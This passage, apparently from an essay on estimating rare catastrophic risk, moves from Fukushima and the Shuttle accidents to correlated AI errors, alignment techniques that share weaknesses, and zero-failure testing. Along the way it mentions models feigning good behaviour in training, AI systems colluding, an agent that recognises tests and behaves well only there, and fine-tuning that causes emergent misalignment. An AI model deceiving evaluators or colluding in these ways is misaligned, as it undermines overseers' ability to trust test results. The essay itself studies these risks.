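A tsunami around 14 metres high reached the plant less than an hour later. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for one of about 6 metres. The water flooded most of the generators, many of the electrical panels and some of the batteries, because they stood in basements or on low ground. It also wrecked the seawater pumps that carried heat away. Only one of the site's 13 generators could still supply power. Without cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted.

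Most of the plant's generators needed seawater for cooling, but three were air-cooled. Two of these still shared a weakness in location with the rest. They stood above the flood in another building, but the water reached their electrical panels in the basement below and made them useless. The third, at Unit 6, kept running, and operators used it to save Units 5 and 6.

The damaged fuel produced hydrogen, which exploded in the buildings of Units 1 and 3. The Unit 4 building also exploded, although its reactor contained no fuel. Investigators concluded that the hydrogen there had probably come from Unit 3 through exhaust pipes that led to a shared stack.

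In 2008, three years before the Fukushima accident, TEPCO's own staff calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, but managers asked for further study instead of building defences. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission later called the accident man-made. Regulators in several countries responded by requiring portable pumps and generators that crews could use if the fixed ones failed, whatever the cause.

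### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce such failures however well people run them. He began with the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument led the operators to believe the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling. Each fault was small, and the operators had no good way to see how the faults were combining.

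Perrow thought two properties made a system prone to this. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. The other is tight coupling, where each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack to stop or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely ruins another. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Nuclear plants have both properties. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

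He also saw a contradiction in how to manage them. Complex systems need people on the spot who can use their judgement, but tightly coupled systems need strict central control, and he doubted that an organisation could provide both. Adding safety devices doesn't remove the problem, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. On US Navy aircraft carriers, they found that crews followed a strict hierarchy for routine work, but when the pace rose, decisions moved to whoever knew most about the problem. Even junior sailors could stop a landing. The crews trained constantly, checked each other's work and rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes. These organisations seemed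 to combine centralised and decentralised control, which Perrow had thought impossible.

The reply shows that organisation makes a large difference, but it has limits as a guide to rare disasters. The researchers chose organisations with good records, and a good record may be partly luck. Carrier crews also launch and land aircraft thousands of times a year, so they learn quickly from small errors. Nobody gets that practice with an event that has never happened. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found that a series of close calls fitted Perrow's account better. In 1968 a bomber serving as a backup safeguard crashed in Greenland while watching over a radar station that would warn of a Soviet attack. If it had hit the station, the sudden loss of contact could have looked like an attack.

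Perrow's theory has a weakness too, because it gives no accident rate. Neither a long safe period nor a single accident can settle whether it is right. The theory is more useful for comparing designs. A coding agent that can delete a database within seconds of a mistaken instruction is part of a tightly coupled system. A firm using the agent could loosen the coupling by holding every deletion for 24 hours, which would give people time to notice a combination of faults that no one had predicted.

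### Errors that AI models share

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system follows the majority when their results differ. Software engineers once hoped that programs written this way would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 by having 27 programmers at two universities each write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million test inputs, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

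In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the programmers. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, of which 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 115 times, but this happened 429 times. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs written by different agents, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

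Many of the faulty programs contained the same mistake in geometry. The specification called for the smallest circle that encloses three points, but the programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger if the points lie nearly in a line. The agents took the same shortcut even though they came from different companies and wrote in different languages.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. However, one very poor program accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and a vote easily removes a single outlier. Voting did much less against the shared mistake. At the 95th percentile, near the bad end of the range, single programs failed 429 times and groups of three failed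 419 times.

A broader study reached a similar conclusion. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems in five languages. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

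Language models also tend to make the same mistakes outside code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. One covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In one case, models from Google and the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

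Random guessing is a low baseline, because a well-written question has one wrong answer that tempts people as well as models. The measure also covers only cases in which both models are wrong, so it doesn't show how often that happens. It is most informative about systems in which one model checks another. If the checker has the same false belief, it marks the error as correct. The researchers found this when they used some models to grade others. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, often most for models from its own company.

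They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs, so the gap may not all be due to error. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is much less likely to get an independent second opinion than you would expect from the number of firms.

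The models in this study are old now, but its finding about accuracy gives little reason to expect newer ones to make more independent mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites other work in which errors also became more alike as models improved. That paper is about companies that use similar models to write, defend and test software. The models that defend and test the software may tend to overlook the same flaws that the model writing it tends to introduce.

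Measurements of complete sets of safeguards are rarer. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes one test of a seven-layer defence against jailbreaks. The layers failed together more often than multiplying their individual failure rates would predict, but most of the correlation disappeared once researchers accounted for the difficulty of each attack. This resembles the example of the hard commands, where safeguards can fail together without sharing a fault.

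### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Some safeguards are training methods meant to make the model itself behave as its developers intend. Several companies combine such methods and call the result defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this protection depends on the methods failing independently. Ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing would have a one in 10 billion chance of all failing together if their failures were independent, but a 10% chance if they always failed in the same conditions.

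They then asked which conditions could defeat which techniques. Three of the seven techniques they chose already fit easily into the way companies train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the people with a model that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.

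The other four are less established. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

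| Condition | Techniques that Dung and Mai mark as vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to accept the extra cost or lower performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI; unclear for debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
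| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave widely | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is no easier than producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models carry lessons from training into new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

The three techniques that are cheapest to use share five of the seven weaknesses, so a company that stacks them gets less protection than it might expect from three layers. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, and together they leave only the weakness in the last row uncovered. But nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model or that the two techniques are compatible. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses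 to one that fails less often but under the same conditions as the others. In the beta-factor example, this is the choice between reducing beta and reducing ordinary failures.

These entries are judgements drawn from the literature, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their text and table disagree in places. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They also leave out monitoring and safety testing, which they consider promising additions because these methods work so differently from the techniques in the table. The larger gap is that the table contains no probabilities. It shows which situations are hard for several techniques, but calculating the chance of joint failure also requires knowing how often those situations arise and how often each technique then fails. If a company uses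 two techniques with a weakness in the same row, they could fail together almost as often as either fails alone, or far less often.

### Can risk assessment allow for dependence?

Nuclear engineers address much of this with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which breaks accidents into sequences of events, gives each event a probability and combines them, using tools such as event trees and fault trees. The method doesn't require the events to be independent. An analyst can enter "tsunami floods the basement" as a single event that disables every generator there. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, say that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence, and they recommend methods that can represent it, including Bayesian networks and copulas. Copulas are mathematical functions that join separate probability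 distributions and specify how strongly the variables move together.

On this view, analysts applied PRA badly at Fukushima. Tsunamis were a known hazard, geologists had evidence of earlier ones, and the site plan showed which equipment stood below the water line. An assessment that used a realistic range of wave heights could have exposed the problem. This defence of PRA is reasonable, and it applies to any shared cause that analysts can identify and whose frequency they can estimate from evidence.

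The nuclear industry's records show how demanding the second condition is. *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures*, a report by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a national laboratory, reviewed 341 common-cause events at American plants from 1989 to 2021. Only ten affected similar equipment in more than one reactor at a site. The NRC's standard models mostly cover duplicate parts within one system of one reactor, partly because the industry records its data that way. They leave out shared causes that affect similar parts in different systems, and the report acknowledges that this understates the risk.

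Existing estimates can change a lot. For a site where two reactors could share four diesel generators, the existing method put the chance that all four fail from a common cause at 4.6 in 100,000. The reviewers thought this extended the link between generators at one reactor too far, and they provisionally cut the estimate to a tenth of that. The figures imply that a single generator fails about 2.7% of the time, so if failures were independent, the chance of all four failing would be roughly 5 in 10 million. The old estimate was more than 80 times that, and the new one is about 9 times. Dependence still accounts for most of the estimated risk, but its size is estimated from a handful of events and a good deal of judgement.

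One of the ten events happened in April 2003, when extreme environmental conditions disabled diesel generators and water strainers at two reactors on the same day. NRC analysts left it out of the data they use to calculate common-cause failure rates. They can model storms and floods separately, so leaving it out isn't necessarily an error. But anyone who uses the rates without such a model will miss the kind of event that destroyed the Fukushima plant.

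AI developers have much less to work with. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that classical probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) assumes analysts can broadly specify in advance how a system fails. That assumption suits a reactor better than a general-purpose model in an open-ended setting. They see Bayesian networks as a way to represent dependence between failures, but experts struggle to supply the probabilities. A yes-or-no outcome that depends on five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Few experts could say how often a human reviewer misses an attack when a particular combination of the refusals, the monitoring model and two other safeguards has failed.

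Developers could collect some of that evidence by attacking all their safeguards together and recording which ones fail on the same attempt. The firm with the coding agent could do the same with its 6,000 bad commands. The results would cover only the attacks the testers tried against one version of the model, and the firm would have to repeat much of the work after the next update.

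## When there is no record to estimate from

Suppose the firm with the coding agent changes its setup and runs a new trial, in which the agent completes 1,000 tasks without trying to delete the wrong data. The failure rate may still be above zero, but the firm can calculate how high it could be before a trial with no such attempts would be surprising.

### What a clean record shows

If the agent fails on each task with probability p, and the tasks are independent, the chance of no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, only about one trial in 23,000 would be clean, so the firm can dismiss that rate. At 0.1%, 37% of trials would be clean, so it can't. Statisticians often draw the line at 5% and look for the rate at which

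(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tasks, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when keyhole surgery was spreading and some surgeons were claiming no deaths. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients can rule out only a death rate above about 3%.

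The bound is less reassuring when a system is in heavy use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates expected failures from test results by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, a rate of 0.3% means 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the developer would need to run three million test tasks without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure a day.

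A test that finds no failures is much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A model that gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to get a clean result as one that gives them 1% of the time. But a model with a rate of 0.05% is only 1.3 times as likely to get a clean result as one with a rate of 0.1%, so a clean result should hardly change anyone's mind about which of those two rates is right.

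Kaur recommends better attacks rather than more prompts. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A failed attempt is then nine times as likely if the model is safe. Getting evidence that strong would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts in the 0.1% case. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence when it fails, however high its success rate. A real team would have to measure these rates on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

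An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Suppose an older agent failed 20 times in 10,000 tasks, a rate of 0.2%. It looks safer than the new agent, whose upper bound is 0.3%, but this compares an average with something close to a worst case. A common Bayesian estimate for n tasks without a failure, 1/(n + 2), gives the new agent a rate of about 0.1%. Adding bounds together is also misleading. If the firm checks the same 1,000 tasks for ten kinds of failure and finds none, the ten bounds add up to 3%, although the bound for all ten kinds combined is still 0.3%.

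*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about both mistakes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) advises analysts to be "candid" rather than "conservative" by using everything they know and carrying the full range of uncertainty into later calculations.

### When real use differs from the test

The rule of three holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use, and testers notice every failure. The table shows how the bound for the firm's 1,000 clean tasks changes when one of these conditions isn't met.

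| Condition | 95% upper bound in real use |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 0.3% |
| The testers notice only half of the failures | 0.6% |
| The agent recognises 900 of the tests and behaves well only in those | 3% |
| The agent can fail only on database migrations, which are 10 of the tests but a fifth of real tasks | 5% |
| The trial is 50 tasks repeated 20 times, and repeats always give the same result | 6% |
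| The agent recognises every test | No useful bound |

A new model is harder to put in the table because, strictly, the 1,000 tasks are evidence only about the version that performed them. The firm can reuse that evidence only if it can argue that the new version is similar enough. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a 1993 paper on safety-critical software, Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity between programs. Even a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. New tools cause the same problem, since an agent newly connected to the firm's billing system can fail in ways that were impossible during the trial.

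Repeated testing can also undermine the bound. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.3%, and after each failure the firm makes a change that has no effect and restarts the count. Each attempt has a 5% chance of reaching 1,000 clean tasks, so the firm has a 64% chance of a clean trial within 20 attempts, even though the system is no safer. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the chance of a kind of failure not yet seen, which stays valid however often a developer checks the results before deciding to stop. The test tasks must still match real use or differ from it in a known way.

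Developers can learn more from a test that finds no failures if they record how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures the small probability that each test query produces a harmful answer, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest among the far larger number of queries in real use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes similar forecasts with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The researchers took 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests and used a random 30% to forecast the worst risks in the rest. The forecasts were reliable, which supports extrapolating from a small test to heavy use. But both groups of queries came from the same collection, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on new kinds of requests.

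### Testing for extreme reliability

Engineers who write aircraft software ran into these limits decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for a single failure to 114 years, but they noted that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

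Fixing faults and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't help much. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. For a system that handles ten inputs a second, the flight requirement is less than 3 in a million billion per input. If the program kept improving at the same pace, it would need 23 repairs to meet that requirement, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Testers tend to find the faults that cause the most failures first, so each further fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

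Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. If every failure rate λ is equally plausible at the start, the clean record leaves each rate with a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over those weights gives

chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

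After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing and a one-in-ten chance of running for another 9,000. An observer who wants even odds of another billion hours without failure needs to have seen a billion already.

Almost everyone starts with some opinion, and a good record with earlier products is a reason for confidence, but that record is usually short. If a company has released ten models by the same process without a disaster, similar reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success. Littlewood and Strigini thought such figures were probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from earlier ones in some important way.

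AI developers can test faster than the aircraft engineers could. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing shrinks to about 16 months. A coding agent's tasks are separate, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. At a dollar a task, three million tests without a failure would cost $3 million, which a large developer could afford.

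Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulated environment is realistic and whether the program that marks the results is correct. They also wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the budget, and denied having set a universal one. Testing could plausibly show that an agent deletes the wrong database less than once in a million tasks, but it can't set a similar bound on epidemics started with a model's help, because no laboratory can run the whole event as a trial.

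Requirements have nevertheless become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini reported that the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, 100 times less often than the equivalent system at the Sizewell B plant. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

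### The chance that the argument is wrong

When testing can't support a very small probability, analysts can try to calculate one from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the condition that the reasoning is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

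P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report calculates a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster. A reader thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 risk of disaster if it is. Multiplying those chances gives one in a million, so the total risk is just over that, about 1,000 times the report's figure. If the disaster did happen, a mistake in the report would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion event.

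To see how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions of biomedical papers. The raw rate was about 6 in 100,000, but one statistical model estimated that it would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also split an argument into its theory, the model built from that theory and the calculations, any of which can fail. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. Hospitals, where people have every reason to calculate carefully, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

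*The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes a safety review of a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Under one set of assumptions, the physicists who did the review put the chance of destroying the Earth below one in 5,000 and called this a comfortable margin. After another physicist, Adrian Kent, read their analysis and pointed out problems, they lowered the published limit tenfold, to one in 50,000. Both figures were upper limits under cautious assumptions, not predictions of the actual risk.

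When the calculated risk is one in a billion, extra uncertainty will usually raise the estimate, because almost any other plausible figure is higher. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, extra uncertainty could just as easily lower an estimate. A more serious difficulty is choosing what the risk would be if the argument is flawed. The next table keeps the chance of a flaw at one in 1,000.

| Risk of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
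|---|---|
| One in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| One in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| One in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |

The answer ranges over a factor of 50,000, and the analyst has little evidence for choosing a row. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to the Large Hadron Collider. It supposes a chance of one in 10 or one in 100 that the safety review was wrong and treats this chance as the main part of the ceiling on the risk. This is correct as a ceiling but far too high as an estimate, because most errors in a proof of safety don't make the feared event likely.

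The argument is much more useful when someone can name the possible flaw. For example, the firm's estimate that one bad command in a million gets past all three safeguards assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the engineers see a 10% chance that a shared cause makes the true rate one in 2,000, the overall estimate becomes roughly one in 20,000, and the firm knows to investigate the shared cause next. Ord and colleagues recommend finding a second, independent argument for the same conclusion, since both arguments would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be wrong.

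### When a few events cause most of the damage

Even with a good estimate of how often something goes wrong, we still have to estimate how large the loss will be. Adults' heights vary so little that measuring 100 people gives a good idea of the average. An average taken from a sample of wars or epidemics is less reliable, because a few events account for most of the deaths. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger.

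The Pareto distribution is a simple model of heavy-tailed losses. The chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible loss and a lower α makes the tail heavier. Suppose incidents with AI agents cost at least $1 million each and α is 1.1. Half of the incidents cost less than $1.9 million, but the average, αm/(α − 1), is $11 million, and only 7% of incidents cost more than that. The worst one in 1,000 incidents causes 53% of all the damage in the long run, but a record of 100 incidents has a 90% chance of containing none that severe. An insurer who based premiums on the average of such a record would usually charge too little.

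More data of the same kind may not correct the error for a long time. If α were 1.05 instead, the typical incident would still cost about $1.9 million, but the average would rise to $21 million. At 1 or below, the formula has no finite average. Real losses have a ceiling, but the average then depends heavily on where the analyst sets it. A ransomware model that assigns every attack an average loss of $3 million would hide this uncertainty, while Kaplan and Garrick's curve of losses would at least show that the far end is a guess. Touzet and colleagues cite heavy tails and sparse data as reasons to keep revising AI risk models as test results and incidents come in.

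### The Reactor Safety Study and the Space Shuttle

Engineers in two older industries estimated the chance of disasters that had not yet happened, and later events let us check their estimates. According to Jackson and colleagues, the 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex system. It put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and that nobody could tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low.

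By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. A rate of one core-damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years would produce 0.7 accidents on average in that time. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, there had been three, involving five reactors. If the estimate were right for all reactors, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 4%.

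That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the study examined two American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design. American reactors have now run for around 5,000 reactor-years with one such accident. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one in that time would be 22%, so half a century of American operation is still not enough to show that the rate was wrong. The study was more clearly right about the kind of accident to expect. It found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators worried about most, and Three Mile Island involved both a small leak and human error.

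NASA's estimates for the Space Shuttle were much further apart. Before the Challenger accident in 1986, managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while many working engineers thought it was closer to one in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, pointed out that at the managers' rate NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The Shuttle was new, but its boosters were solid-fuel rockets, a type with a long record. Feynman cited 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of such rockets, or about one in 25.

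Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. After 24 successes, an observer could rule out only failure rates above about 12%, so the record gave almost no support to a failure rate of one in 100,000. NASA also had evidence of near misses. Hot gas had damaged the booster seals on earlier flights, but managers took the safe landings as a sign that the damage was tolerable.

Later assessments were far less optimistic. A 1995 assessment put the risk at roughly one in 140 per flight. NASA lost Columbia in 2003, after insulating foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. In 1990, Paté-Cornell and a colleague had identified falling insulation as a main source of damage to the heat-shield tiles. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68. Its analysts then estimated that the risk had been roughly one in 10 on the early flights and had fallen to about one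 in 90 by the last ones.

The early figure may be a little high, since a one in 10 risk of failure would give only an 8% chance of 24 successes in a row. It is also based partly on faults that engineers discovered later. Even so, the managers' number was wrong by a factor of hundreds or thousands, while the engineers' rough guess was within about a factor of ten.

### How reliable experts are on AI

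Most estimates of AI risk come from asking experts, and people are poor at noticing gaps in what they are given. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed participants diagrams of reasons why a car might not start, and found that the participants were quite insensitive to what the diagrams left out.

Experts have also misjudged the pace of AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard tests, though these misses probably share a cause and shouldn't count as separate failures.

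Other predictions have been wrong in the opposite direction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because computers would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists.

For long-term risks, there is no outcome yet to show which forecasters are right. In the same tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. The groups still disagreed after months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer on extinction or similarly permanent loss of human control was 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least 10%.

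The wording mattered even more for questions about timing. The researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. The 69-year gap between two versions of nearly the same question suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate to report.

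### The case for using rough numbers

Littlewood and Strigini describe respected colleagues who see probabilities for design faults as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people who disagree about a safety method are already disagreeing about how often accidents will happen. Probabilities make that disagreement explicit. They can also show that nobody has good grounds for confidence in a system before its release, which Littlewood and Strigini consider a benefit.

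People who state their estimates as numbers can also change their minds by the right amount, provided that the evidence can distinguish between their views. Suppose the firm's engineers are evenly split between a failure rate of one in 100 and one in 10,000. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the odds in favour of the lower rate are about 21,000 to one. If they are instead split between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, the same trial only moves the odds from 50:50 to 52:48 in favour of the lower rate, so for practical purposes the engineers would still be relying on their original opinions.

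An estimate can do harm when somebody has a reason to want it low, as NASA's managers did. Koessler and colleagues list this incentive among the drawbacks of numerical risk limits for AI, and they consider current risk estimates highly unreliable. They still recommend that companies set such limits, because a limit written down in advance makes it harder to decide later that whatever risk a model poses is acceptable. They propose that companies use the numbers to help choose capability thresholds and to inform release decisions, but not to settle those decisions.

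Rough numbers are most useful when the whole range of estimates leads to the same decision. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, the tournament's estimates of extinction risk come to about one in 20,000 per year from the superforecasters and one in 2,600 from the specialists. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death from a plant as broadly acceptable below one in a million per year and unacceptable above one in 10,000. By that standard, the specialists' figure is unacceptable and the superforecasters' is between the two limits, so neither is broadly acceptable. This would still be true if the superforecasters' figure were ten times too high, but not if it were a hundred times too high.

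## When the cause is not on the list

Rough numbers can support a decision about a risk only if somebody has written the risk down. When the firm with the coding agent adds up its risks, one missing from the list contributes nothing to the total, as if its probability were zero. Kaplan and Garrick created their "other" category to prevent this, but somebody still has to remember to fill it in.

### The completeness problem

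Suppose the firm finds nine ways to lose its customer database permanently and estimates their combined probability at 0.8 in 1,000 per year. Its limit is one in 1,000, so the agent passes. That result is justified only if all the unlisted ways add less than 0.2 in 1,000. Nobody at the firm has examined or recorded that assumption.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written for MIRI by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes the same complaint about five AI companies' frameworks as they stood in early 2025. They think the companies implicitly claim that any risk outside a framework is small enough to ignore. Anthropic's policy at the time called for a compelling case that no unexamined threat carried substantial risk. It also left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that companies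 should allow for more risk where they understand less, and they want companies to publish an estimate of total risk that includes unknown routes. Any such figure would be hard to defend, but leaving out unknown routes treats their risk as zero, which is also hard to defend.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the frameworks as an extra layer for the most extreme risks, on top of broader company policies. It adds that some developers study how people use released models and consult experts from fields outside the current list. An unlisted risk may therefore get attention somewhere in the company, but it still has no threshold, so no test result can trigger a safeguard or a halt for it.

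Making the list longer helps, but people may not notice what is still missing, as with Fischhoff's diagrams of car faults. The AI Risk Repository, a public collection started at MIT, opened in 2024 with 777 risks taken from 43 earlier documents. A reader could easily assume that a catalogue of that size covers the whole field. Ziosi and colleagues cite Koessler and Schuett's warning that such taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness when they are based on little data.

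Gaps in the list matter even more when somebody is looking for them. If accidents happen at random, a list that covers 99% of the routes to failure misses few accidents. But an attacker who can search for the other 1% will use it every time, and so might a capable agent that is trying hard to finish its task.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which describes a failure they found by chance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. Each example paired an ordinary programming request with a reply whose code contained security flaws that the reply did not mention.

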